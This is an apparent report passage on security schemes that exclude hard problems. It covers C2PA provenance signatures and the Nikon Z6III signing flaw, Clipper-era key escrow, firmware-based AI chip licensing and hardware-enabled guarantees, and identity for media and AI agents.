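Suppose a working scheme brings the newspaper a benefit of 4 and a trusted but failing one does it a harm of 1. The threshold is then 0.2. Neither the five-part scheme from earlier, at 0.13, nor the version with four greatly improved parts, at 0.19, is worth adopting. The version with progress on the excluded part is worth adopting, at 0.33. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the threshold would be 0.5 and the newspaper should reject all three.

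H depends heavily on what people believe about the scheme. If its promoters say plainly that one part is unsolved, the editor may keep phoning photographers, and H might fall to 0.2. The threshold then drops to about 0.05, and even the original scheme is worth having. The benefit would probably shrink too, because the editor would avoid fewer phone calls, but it would have to fall from 4 to about 1.3 before the scheme stopped being worthwhile. This is a practical reason to require that a headline claim keep its caveat, since omitting it can turn a useful scheme into a harmful one.

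A third choice, besides adopting or rejecting the scheme, is to test it first. Pauker and Kassirer calculated two thresholds between which the doctor should order a test before deciding. For a safety scheme, the test would be a trial in which people try to break the weakest part before anyone relies on it. Good figures for B and H will rarely exist, but rough ones are often enough to show whether the threshold is nearer 0.05 or 0.75.

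### The theorem of the second best

A part can belong in the ideal scheme without being worth having on its own. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's theorem of the second best, published in 1956, shows why in economics. It concerns an economy that reaches the best outcome only if several conditions all hold. If one of them can't be met, meeting the others is still possible but in general no longer the best course.

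The encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* gives the example of a monopoly that charges more than it costs to make one more unit. Suppose such a monopoly runs a city's buses and nobody can make it lower its fares. In an ideal economy, train fares would equal the cost of carrying one more passenger. With the buses overpriced, that rule draws too many people onto the trains, including some whom the buses could carry more cheaply. Slightly higher train fares may therefore be better.

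The theorem removes the guarantee that partial progress helps, so people have to examine each case. It doesn't show that partial progress is useless or that doing nothing is better. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) rejected Ng's claim that meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is the best policy in quite general circumstances, because the effect of any one change varies with its context. The same argument undermines any general rule against partial measures.

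*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay from the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the theorem as something for blackboard demonstrations that can't advance the analysis of public issues. Nobody has derived comparable conditions for AI safety, so the mathematics doesn't transfer directly, but the warning still applies wherever parts interact. Improving a part never does harm in the product formula, but it can when parts interact. For example, if phones displayed the green tick more prominently while thieves could still sign forgeries with stolen keys, the forgeries would become more convincing, even though a clear display belongs in any ideal scheme.

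### Raising an attacker's costs

Defenders of partial schemes make a good point when they reply that making an attack harder is valuable even if it makes nothing secure. Security engineers compare the effort needed to break a defence, called its work factor, with the resources of the likely attacker. A four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, is a reasonable defence against somebody typing one guess every five seconds, who would need 26 days to try them all. It is almost no defence against a program that tries a million a second and would finish in less than half a second.

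Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to forge pictures, and their expected gains are spread evenly from nothing to £1,000. About 990 of them will go ahead if a forgery costs £10, and about 700 if it costs £300. The higher cost deters about 290 people, though anyone determined can still forge a picture. If people can remove or forge the marks on AI content, much of the case for such marks has to be that they reduce the number of forgers by making forgery more expensive.

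The reply works only if the scheme raises the cost of the attacker's cheapest route. If breaking a signature costs millions and a stolen key costs £50, a stronger signature makes no difference to a forger who knows where to buy keys. Key theft, the excluded problem, still limits the whole scheme because it sets the price of a forgery. Some attackers won't know about the cheaper route, which gives the defender some protection until someone starts selling it as a service.

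How much the extra cost helps also depends on the kind of harm. Each forged picture does separate damage, so deterring 290 forgers is a real gain. Where a single success could be a catastrophe, as with a biological weapon, higher costs help less, because they tend to deter the people with the least money and motivation first and leave the better-funded, more determined people who matter most.

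## Signing keys in records of how media were made

The best-supported scheme for recording the history of pictures, videos and sound recordings uses digital signatures, so its records are only as trustworthy as the keys used to sign them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the scheme as an open technical standard. Companies show its records to the public under the name Content Credentials. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) says it aims to tackle "the extraordinary challenge of trusting media", a much broader problem than signatures can solve.

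### How a file gets its record

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera runs the picture's bytes through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, typically 256 binary digits long. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera then writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One contains the picture's hash, and others may give the camera model, the time, or whether AI made the image.

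Next, the camera hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a document called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If H is the hash function and a₁ to aₙ are the assertions, the signature is, apart from some housekeeping details,

s = Sign(private key; H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ))

If someone changes the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they change the assertion to fit, it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim too, the signature fails. The camera stores the assertion, claim and signature in the file, along with a certificate for its public key. It can also add a signed date from a timestamping service and a signed statement from the certificate authority that the certificate was valid when the camera used it. Editing software can add its own signed record and keep the old ones, so the file builds up a history.

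The picture's hash must skip the part of the file that holds the record, since a record can't contain its own hash. The hash may also skip other parts, such as location data that a photographer might want to delete later.

A program that checks these records is called a validator. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), which is version 2.3 of the standard, its main steps are:

1. Find the record in the file and read the claim.
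2. Check any timestamp, and check that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list. The coalition maintains the official list.
3. Check the signature on the claim with the signer's public key.
4. Look for evidence that the authority has revoked the certificate.
5. Recalculate the hashes of the assertions and the picture, and compare them with the signed ones.

As with any digital signature, a pass doesn't show whether the right person or device was using the key.

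### What the coalition left out

In its security document for version 2.0 of its standard, C2PA assumes that attackers have no access to private keys, though it expects them to try to get it. The coalition says that signing keys must stay confidential and that a leak could undermine the standard's other guarantees, but it treats enforcing this confidentiality as out of scope.

The coalition lists a stolen signing key as a threat. It warns that a thief can attach a false record to any file, and that the record will pass validation until the authority revokes the certificate and whoever is checking learns of the revocation. The coalition advises signers to keep keys in secure hardware, avoid using one key for several purposes, and revoke a key as soon as they suspect a theft. If a certificate cannot be revoked, the coalition may have to drop the authority that issued it from the trust list,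 which also invalidates every honest record that depends on that authority.

All of this was advice rather than a requirement. At that stage the coalition had no rules on how issuers should decide who gets a signing key either, and simply recommended that they make the process hard to abuse. (It also took the identity of human authors out of the core standard in version 2.0, which is a separate exclusion.)

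The coalition has since taken on some of this work. Version 2.2, from May 2025, restricted the official trust list to certificates issued specifically for signing these records. The coalition also launched a conformance programme in 2025 to certify products, and its white paper puts the trust list and certificate policy under that programme. Quinn (2025), in slides for the news-technology body IPTC, said that an older, interim trust list would be frozen on 1 January 2026, although files signed under it would still count as valid by the old rules. Issuing keys is therefore now someone's responsibility, which it was not in version 2.0.

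Adobe told business customers that the programme lets organisations certify that their products meet "the highest standards of authenticity and trust". As an example, Adobe cited Google's Pixel 10 phone, which had reached the top security tier.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced firmware for its Z6III camera with an "Authenticity Service" that it said increases the credibility of images. The service, still in beta, gave each participating camera a certificate so that it could sign its photographs. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign an image it should have rejected, which came from another camera that had no certificate.

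Nikon confirmed the problem the same day, 4 September. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) carried the company's suspension notice on 5 September. Within a few weeks, Horshack had also got his camera to use its valid key to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He made clear in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* that he hadn't stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

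According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone*, suspending the service stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon then emailed its users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This affected honest photographers' pictures as well as Horshack's picture of a pug. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* printed the email in full.

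The revocation almost certainly took effect in September 2025, although the security researchers who later analysed the standard date it to November. By 22 September, PetaPixel was reporting that Horshack's images failed whenever someone forced a validator to check for revocation. They would hardly have failed if the certificate had still been valid. The researchers' own summary, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a test carried out "over six months" after the revocation, and November was less than six months before that date.

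The episode was over within 26 days of the firmware's release for anyone whose software checked for revoked certificates, but most people's software didn't. The validators available at the time could check but didn't by default, so they went on accepting the pug image. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default, and said he thought Nikon had done everything it could. heise's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that Nikon also switched off verification on its own website for all its cameras, while other sites still accepted the false images. Nikon warns in its manual that a camera that hasn't reconnected still shows a revoked certificate as valid.

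### Why checking for revocation is optional

The coalition had a reasonable privacy concern when it left this check to the validator's discretion. Validators usually find out whether a certificate is still good by querying the issuing authority over the internet. C2PA's *Content Credentials* notes that the query can reveal to an observer which file somebody is examining, "and so this query is optional". If each camera has its own certificate, the authority could learn that someone at a particular internet address was looking at a picture from a particular camera. That could be dangerous if the picture shows police violence and the police can obtain the authority's records.

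A validator that skips the query must record a code meaning "skipped". The standard classes this code as information rather than failure, so the file can still pass.

One way to protect the viewer is to have the signer contact the authority instead. Before signing, the camera or editing program gets a fresh statement that its certificate is valid and stores it in the file. The standard recommends this, and it works well against a thief who uses a key that the authority has already revoked. It wouldn't have caught the pug image, because nobody had yet decided to revoke Nikon's certificate when Horshack's camera used it.

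Different defaults alone would not solve this problem. The coalition wants a photograph to stay valid even if its signer's certificate later expires or the authority revokes it, which is fair to a photographer whose key is stolen years afterwards. But a forgery made before anyone notices a theft or a bug also dates from a time when the certificate was valid. To catch it, the authority has to backdate the revocation, and the validator has to check the certificate's status again later.

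Another option is for validators to download an authority's whole list of revoked certificates. This reveals which authority they are interested in, but not which picture they are checking. The standard forbids signing software to use such lists, on the grounds that they are large and take time to download. The researchers who analysed the standard think this is a mistake and that lists protect privacy much better than individual queries. They are probably right about privacy, but the size of the lists is harder to judge. The blogger Sean Goedecke found only 26 certificates on the official trust list, so there would be few lists to fetch. However, each list could grow very long if every camera and phone had its own certificate.

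Validator libraries differ in whether they query the authority online. In the open-source library *c2pa 0.85.2*, from 2026, this depends on a policy setting. Encypher's validator library makes no online queries and reads only the evidence stored in the file, so that it can work offline and always give the same result for the same inputs. Both goals are sensible, but a validator built this way can't detect a revocation that happened after signing.

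### The 2026 security analysis

The most thorough outside study so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with co-authors from the US National Security Agency and the forensics firm Hacker Factor. The paper, published in April and revised in June, examines version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. Krawetz has persistently criticised the standard since 2021, but much of the evidence consists of files that other people can test themselves.

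The team used formal methods for part of the study. They described mathematically how the signer, timestamping service and validator exchange messages, and used a program to search for every essentially different way the exchange could go when an attacker interferes. They were looking for cases in which the signer and the validator both finish normally but disagree about what happened.

In their summary, Golaszewski and colleagues find only two security promises in the standard. One is that validators can detect tampering with the record. The other, which they call weak file integrity, is that validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They argue that any trustworthy provenance system needs three more:

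- The signer and the validator should agree on the timestamp.
- Validators that use the same version and trust lists should agree on whether a record is valid.
- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that the standard achieves none of the five goals. By April, their argument against all five was that validators need not check for revocation, so an attacker with a compromised key can sign whatever they like. When two of them presented the work in February, the abstract in UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) said that the standard did achieve its limited goal of exposing tampering with assertions, and that signer and validator agreed on the assertions' content in the formal models. The core of the protocol seems to work as long as the keys are sound, but the coalition had left key security out of scope.

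Other weaknesses can be exploited without a compromised key. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without detection. The team also changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, part of the phone range that Adobe had cited as proof of the programme's maturity. Google's software had left the location out of the hash, so a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning.

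They also tested Horshack's pug image on two certified validators, months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, which was the reason that mattered. The conformance programme had done little to prevent this. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it set no security requirements for validators and relied largely on companies' reports about their own products.

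Honest users' records can also become invalid when certificates expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. In the standard's introductory example, the record of a signed photograph "would remain valid indefinitely". The detailed rules require a trusted timestamp for this. Without one, a record is valid only until the signer's certificate expires.

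The coalition has acted on some of the criticism. Version 2.3, from January 2026, lets a record include the version of the standard it follows, which the researchers had found missing. C2PA promoted the release mainly for its support for live video and more file types. But the online check for revocation stayed optional, and the coalition also allowed parts of a file to be left out of the hash with another hashing method, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. They report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

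### Provenance and truth

Defenders of the standard often reply that critics expect too much of it. In its explainer for version 2.4, C2PA says that provenance alone can't show whether content is true or accurate, and that the standard is not a cure-all for misinformation. It recommends using the records alongside fact-checking, media literacy and tools for detecting fakes. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a television screen, and a viewer who thinks the photograph shows a real event has misunderstood what the signature means. Golaszewski and colleagues accept this distinction.

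Provenance records describe how a picture was made, not whether the picture is misleading. That is a good answer to complaints about staged scenes, but it doesn't help with keys, because a stolen key or a misused camera makes the record itself false. The record on Horshack's pug picture indicated that a Nikon camera had taken a photograph when none had.

The coalition's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Its glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that cryptography can show to be free from tampering. The explainer describes a badge that marks a file and its provenance for users as "authentic and intact". Under the glossary's definition this is a modest technical claim, but hardly anyone who sees the badge will have read that definition.

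How apps display these results is becoming more important because laws coming into force in 2026 call for wide use of such labels. An attacker can also manipulate the signals to make a real picture appear synthetic. Linking a signed record to an invisible watermark justifies much more confidence than either alone, and helps when a platform has stripped out the record. It does little about a compromised key, since anyone who can sign a false record can generally add a watermark that points to it.

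### Which failures came from the exclusion

None of these failures began with a stolen key. Nikon's false signatures came from an ordinary firmware bug, and the coalition had already listed the misuse of a signing device among its threats. The replaceable timestamp is a design flaw in a part of the system that the coalition set out to secure. The false location resulted from a deliberate exclusion, made so that people could remove private details, but that exclusion has nothing to do with keys. The case against the coalition for putting the confidentiality of keys out of scope is therefore weak. The coalition stated its assumptions, camera makers and software companies agreed to guard their own keys, and the conformance programme now oversees who gets one.

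The revocation failure does trace to an excluded problem. The pug image first passed because of the bug, but it kept passing after September 2025 because the standard lets validators skip the revocation check. This failure comes close to meeting all four conditions for offloading.

Revocation is necessary because, by the coalition's own account, records signed with a stolen key pass checks until the revocation reaches the people checking them. It is also hard because nobody can recall a certificate once copies of it have spread, as Kohnfelder recognized in 1978. The coalition deliberately invented as little as possible and built on existing hashes, signatures and certificates. Its own achievement was getting rival companies to adopt a common format, which can't have been easy. Telling thousands of independent programs about a bad certificate, quickly and without exposing what people are looking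 at, looks at least as difficult.

No single party is responsible for the whole problem either. Nikon revoked the certificates, but nobody had taken responsibility for making validators recognise the revocation. The coalition could require this through the conformance programme but so far has not.

The explainer says that if a well-known publisher signs a file, someone who knows the publisher can tell that the file "definitely came from them, and wasn't manipulated". That is true only if nobody else has used the publisher's key, or if the publisher has noticed the misuse and revoked the certificate and the reader's software has checked for this. The explainer leaves out this condition, but the technical standard includes it, in a clause that says checking for revocation is optional and explains why.

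In that sentence, and in the badge that calls a file "authentic and intact", the coalition is offloading. In the standard itself it isn't.

The repair could take little work. Validators already have to record when they skip the online check, so an app could show "signature valid, revocation not checked" instead of a plain tick. A picture editor who saw that message would at least know to phone the photographer to check.

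## Keys held by authorities, from encryption escrow to AI chip licences

Some proposals require a public authority, or someone acting for one, to hold a key that controls other people's devices. In the 1990s, governments wanted such keys so they could read encrypted calls and files. Since 2024, researchers have proposed similar keys that would control whether an AI chip can run at all.

### The Clipper chip and what came after it

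In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt phone calls while still letting investigators listen to them. Third parties would hold a copy of each chip's key in trust, an arrangement known as key escrow.

Every chip had a serial number and a secret key, which the programmers split into two halves. To recombine them, investigators would compare the halves digit by digit in binary, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If one half is 0110 and the other is 1101, the key is 1011. Either half alone is just a random number. With each call, the chip sent its serial number and the key for that call, which it encrypted with its own secret key. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would take the serial number to the two escrow agents, get half the key from each, combine the halves and decrypt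 the call.

In February 1994 the government named the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents. Critics objected that both belonged to the government that wanted to listen in, but specific agencies were at least responsible for holding the keys. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while bypassing the escrow, and few people bought the devices.

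The administration then turned to "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the keys. From the end of 1996, it let firms export stronger encryption if they promised to build such systems. By 2014, when FBI director James Comey was pressing for access to encrypted phones, officials were making much the same demand but no longer said who should hold the keys or how. They asked technology companies to find a way.

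### Why the critics wanted a specification

In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie, Ross Anderson, Bruce Schneier and Josh Benaloh, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They asked what it would take to meet the government's requirements, and took no position on any particular bill or product. A company that wants a spare key to its own files can lock one in a safe and take a day to fetch it. The government wanted key holders to respond within two hours, at any time of day, without the user knowing. If everyone used such a system, thousands of key holders would look after tens of millions of keys and serve thousands of police forces. Nobody had built anything like it, and the group expected it to be costly and much less secure than ordinary encryption.

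All eleven returned to the subject with four others in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They pointed out that many systems now delete the key to a conversation once it is over, so that no key is left to steal later. Storing keys for the authorities would reverse this good practice and give attackers a single target. They also asked which countries' police would get access to an app with users all over the world. But much of their complaint was that officials had proposed nothing specific enough to assess, and they asked for detailed specifications.

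Many of the missing details weren't cryptographic. Only governments could say which agencies might ask for a key, how quickly they needed it and what would happen when another country asked too. Officials could reply that designing the system was the experts' job, but that reply has some merit only for the cryptographic details.

Who uses a key, and how often, can matter more than the cryptography. Suppose each use carries a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the key, through a mistake or a bribe. Using it 20 times a year creates a risk of about 0.02% a year, while using it 50,000 times a year raises that to about 39%. A proposal that leaves out who will use the key, or how often, could carry either risk.

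Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, offered a specification, which Steven Levy described in *Wired* in April 2018. A phone would encrypt its passcode with the manufacturer's public key and store the result. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a vault. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze its contents.

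Ozzie argued that manufacturers could guard such a key because they already guard similar ones. Apple and others hold the keys that sign software updates, and a thief who got one could do enormous damage. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, and other critics replied that a company signs updates fairly rarely and can restrict the job to a few people. They said it would need the unlocking key every day, for requests from police forces across the country and probably abroad, and that manufacturers without Apple's resources would need vaults for their keys too. In other words, Ozzie had compared a key used 20 times a year with one used 50,000 times. His proposal was still an advance, because it said who should hold the key and so gave critics something specific to dispute.

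### A chip that runs only with a licence

An offline licence gives permission to compute, rather than access to anything private. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version he could. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence that meets four conditions:

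- The licence names this chip.
- Its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a sensible figure, so not a negative one, for instance.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the chip's firmware (its built-in software).

The chip then records the licence number and counts down the cycles as it works. At zero it stops until it gets another licence. It doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can deliver licences by any route. A stolen chip would soon be useless, and in an emergency the regulator could stop chips by withholding new licences. Petrie thought a firmware update might let existing chips with fairly common security features support this within a year.

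Anyone with the regulator's private key could make licences that chips would accept as genuine. Petrie gives this problem one paragraph, in which he says that keeping the key secure is very important and suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, might have to sign each licence. He adds that this depends partly on which organisations regulate the chips. Later he writes that these organisations "are left unspecified here", except that they probably shouldn't be chip manufacturers, who might not want the bad publicity of refusing a licence.

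The problem must be solved and has no owner, but this isn't offloading, because Petrie states the exclusion openly. He calls his design minimal and "not intended to be authoritative", and claims in his abstract only that it could "partially solve" urgent security and trade problems. But the objection in *Keys Under Doormats* still applies, because nobody can tell how secure the scheme would be until someone says who will hold the key and how.

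### How hard the licensing key would be to guard

In some ways a licensing key would be less dangerous than an escrow key. A thief with an escrow key may be able to read messages sent years ago, which can't be made secret again, while a thief with a licensing key can only run chips until the authority replaces the key. Ozzie's argument is also stronger for licensing keys, because the chip manufacturer already has to guard the key that signs its firmware. Anyone who stole that signing key could pass off altered firmware as genuine and remove the licence check.

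But the regulator would use its key far more often than a manufacturer signs updates. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Licensing that many chips continuously would take about 5.7 million signatures a year. Only an automated system could do this, and an intruder who took control of it could issue licences without stealing the key.

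Longer licences would reduce the number of signatures. They may also be necessary, because the chip might have to record each used licence in tiny fuses that blow only once, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds are free. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years at the rate above. But a chip with a six-month licence could keep running for up to six months after the regulator decided to stop it.

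Replacing a stolen key is a harder problem. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the authority's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This prevents the chip's owner from substituting another key, but also prevents the authority from replacing its own after a theft. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer could issue new firmware containing a new public key, but the owner would have to install it, and an owner with a supply of forged licences has a strong incentive not to. By contrast, people checking a signed photograph's certificate usually want to know if it is bad.

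O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licences "primarily a policy question, not a technical question", though they say technical researchers could help by designing ways for several parties to issue licences jointly. Their list of attacks on licences omits theft of the authority's key, which Petrie had included. The escrow debate suggests that policy and technology are hard to separate, since the number of key holders and the speed of their response largely determine how secure the system can be.

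### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Three reports from April 2025 go much further. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned them to explore flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor can enforce rules and sign statements about the AI chip's work, for instance that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secrets inside, including the device's signing key, and may destroy the AI chip as well.

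The processor could also block the AI chip unless its owner regularly installs an update, perhaps every three months. The purpose is to keep rules and security fixes current, but the updates would also largely solve the problem of stolen keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that an update can change the list of authorities whose signatures count. A stolen key would then stop working when the old firmware expired, provided that the thieves didn't have enough keys to approve updates themselves.

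Petrie and Aarne give a short program that accepts an update if at least k of the n listed authorities have validly signed it. Each authority has its own key, so the scheme is simpler than the one used in the IACR's election: nobody has to divide a secret or send pieces of it over private channels.

As in that election, requiring more keys protects against theft but makes obstruction easier. A thief needs k keys to forge an approval, while n − k + 1 authorities can block one by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. With three authorities, the options are:

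| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Authorities needed to block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, and the best choice depends on what the authorities are signing. If a licence from any one authority is enough, they can shut down somebody's chips only if they all refuse. This protects owners from abuse, but it lets a thief with a single key license any chip.

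In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would require all the authorities, which they call approvers, to sign any change to the rules. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. To prevent a disagreement from shutting down every chip, they would let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update.

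A lost key would be more awkward than a disagreement, because it acts as a veto that nobody can withdraw. If every change to the rules needs every key's signature, the lost key cannot be replaced, because replacing it would need its own signature. A majority could keep the chips running, but nobody could change the rules. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to need different numbers of signatures, so a majority could have the power to replace a key. But that majority could then override a state's veto by replacing its key, even if the state had not lost it.

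Aarne and Petrie also consider that an approver might sign a new, stricter update in public while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. One of their remedies is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details as "a topic for further research".

The proposed protections for the chips are much more specific. An international body would keep a registry of chips, data centres and chip factories, and inspect them at random. The factories would have cameras and representatives of each major bloc on site, and factory staff would undergo background checks. Inspectors would also test about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips through, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. There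 is no comparable plan for guarding the approvers' keys, although someone who stole enough of them could change the rules on every chip without entering a factory.

The research plan also leaves out how authorities should keep their keys. Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys among the threats, but the four projects they outline, which would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years, cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the recording of computations and the checking of rules. Engineers could design the equipment for storing keys and the procedure for replacing a lost one, even though they can't decide which governments will hold keys.

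The reports therefore solve part of the problem by describing how a chip should check several authorities' signatures and accept new signers. They mention key theft but not how to prevent it, and they propose states as key holders, though no state has agreed to the role. They are mostly careful about these limits, but in a passage on the advantages of enforced rules, Petrie and colleagues write that "even rogue actors could not violate rules". That is true only if no rogue actor obtains enough keys, a condition the passage omits.

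### Keys in treaty verification

Much of this difficulty disappears if states use the devices only to check on one another. Nobody has to force updates, because each signed statement can show which version of the checks produced it. Verifiers still need to know that a signature came from a genuine device, so they need a list of the devices' public keys, much like the public file that Diffie and Hellman imagined in 1976. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring chip production should publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. This is a good way to avoid having to trust one party with the file, since a false entry would show up as a disagreement between the lists.

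The devices' private keys are more exposed than an authority's, because an authority can keep its key in a guarded room, while the devices' keys sit inside equipment that belongs to the party under inspection. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said that researchers had broken the protections of hardware security modules, which are built to guard secrets, whenever they had got hold of one.

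Baker and colleagues want states to be cautious about verification tools that can also shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. In a footnote they describe another arrangement, in which the inspected state would approve its own licences using a small, known set of its own chips. The verifying state would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would see every licence, but it could not refuse one.

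This proposal comes closer than the others to saying who would hold the keys and under what conditions. The inspected state has no reason to steal them, since it can already approve whatever it likes. The verifier only has to make sure it sees every approval. Loss still matters, because sabotage of the approving chips could leave the state without licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. But the verifier gives up the power to stop the chips, so if it saw a licence that broke the treaty, it would have to respond in some other way.

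## Knowing who is behind an image, an agent or a cloud account

Even a perfectly guarded key proves only that today's user holds the same key as yesterday's. People who ask about identity usually want more than that, and the word covers three things. Continuity means that two actions come from the same source. Legal identity means that the source is a particular person or company. Accountability means that a court, a regulator or a business partner with leverage over that person or company can make them answer for what they did.

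None of these guarantees the others. An anonymous blogger who signs every post has continuity without a name. A swindler whose name and address are known may avoid being held accountable because he lives in a country that won't extradite him. An online seller with a pseudonym can be accountable if she would lose a deposit with the marketplace by cheating.

Cryptography is very good at establishing continuity, meaning that the same key was used each time. Legal identity also needs an issuer who checks the evidence before vouching for a name, and accountability needs an institution with the power to enforce it. A proposal can therefore solve continuity, assume the issuer and the institution exist, and still describe the result as identity.

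### Taking people out of the C2PA standard

Early versions of the C2PA standard for signed provenance records let a record name the people behind a picture. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed that option and limited "actors" to hardware or software. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, reports that the drafters called this a philosophical change. Creators can still attach a statement of identity, but C2PA no longer defines its format and warns that the statement's security depends on the identity specification the creator chose.

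The coalition had good privacy reasons for wanting to separate how a file was made from who made it. Its study of possible harms covers governments that issue digital certificates to every citizen. If the law also required journalists to attach their identity to what they post, officials could use the signatures to find and persecute them.

Removing names gives only partial protection. An election specialist who tested the standard on an observation mission warned that the data in a record can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. If a photographer puts her name to one picture, anyone who can tell that another came from the same phone can link it to her too.

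The change also had a drawback for people who want to be identified. Kaye and Dixon found that some news organisations consider the publisher's identity the most important part of the record. A voter who checks a candidate's video wants to know whether it came from the campaign. A valid signature from a well-known editing program doesn't show this, because an impostor can use the same program.

A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took on the problem almost at once. It first met on 20 February 2024 and approved its specification that September. Its *Identity Assertion* (2024) adds another signature to the record, independent of the one from the camera or program. The specification distinguishes the credential holder, who controls the signing key, from the named actor, whose role in making the file is described in the record. They may be different people, such as a press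 officer and a candidate, and the specification notes only "an implied trust relationship" between them. Getting from continuity to legal identity depends on that relationship.

The group wrote the format, but other organisations have to check the names. In version 1.1, an intermediary can collect evidence about a person from social media sites and identity-checking companies, verify it, and attach a credential to each file the person makes. This evidence can be a driving licence, a professional credential, a social media account or a digital wallet. A driving licence is evidence of legal identity, while control of a social media account may show only continuity, so an app that displays both as "verified" hides the difference.

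C2PA's exclusion was fair because the coalition stated it, narrowed the standard to match, and had a successor working on the problem within weeks. But the security document that announces the change still contains the old claim that a signature provides "the identity of the signing individual, organization, software system or hardware device", even though the standard no longer covered the identity of individuals and organisations.

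### AI agents and proof of personhood

An AI agent is a system that acts for somebody, for instance by booking travel or running software. A website that deals with one may want to know which agent it is, whose it is, and who is liable if something goes wrong.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up safety certifications or find out whom to contact about a malfunction. In the implementation the paper works through, the companies that deploy the systems provide the identifiers. This suits reputable companies, but someone running an openly available model on a private computer would issue the identifier for their own system, even if they were the one suspected of misusing it.

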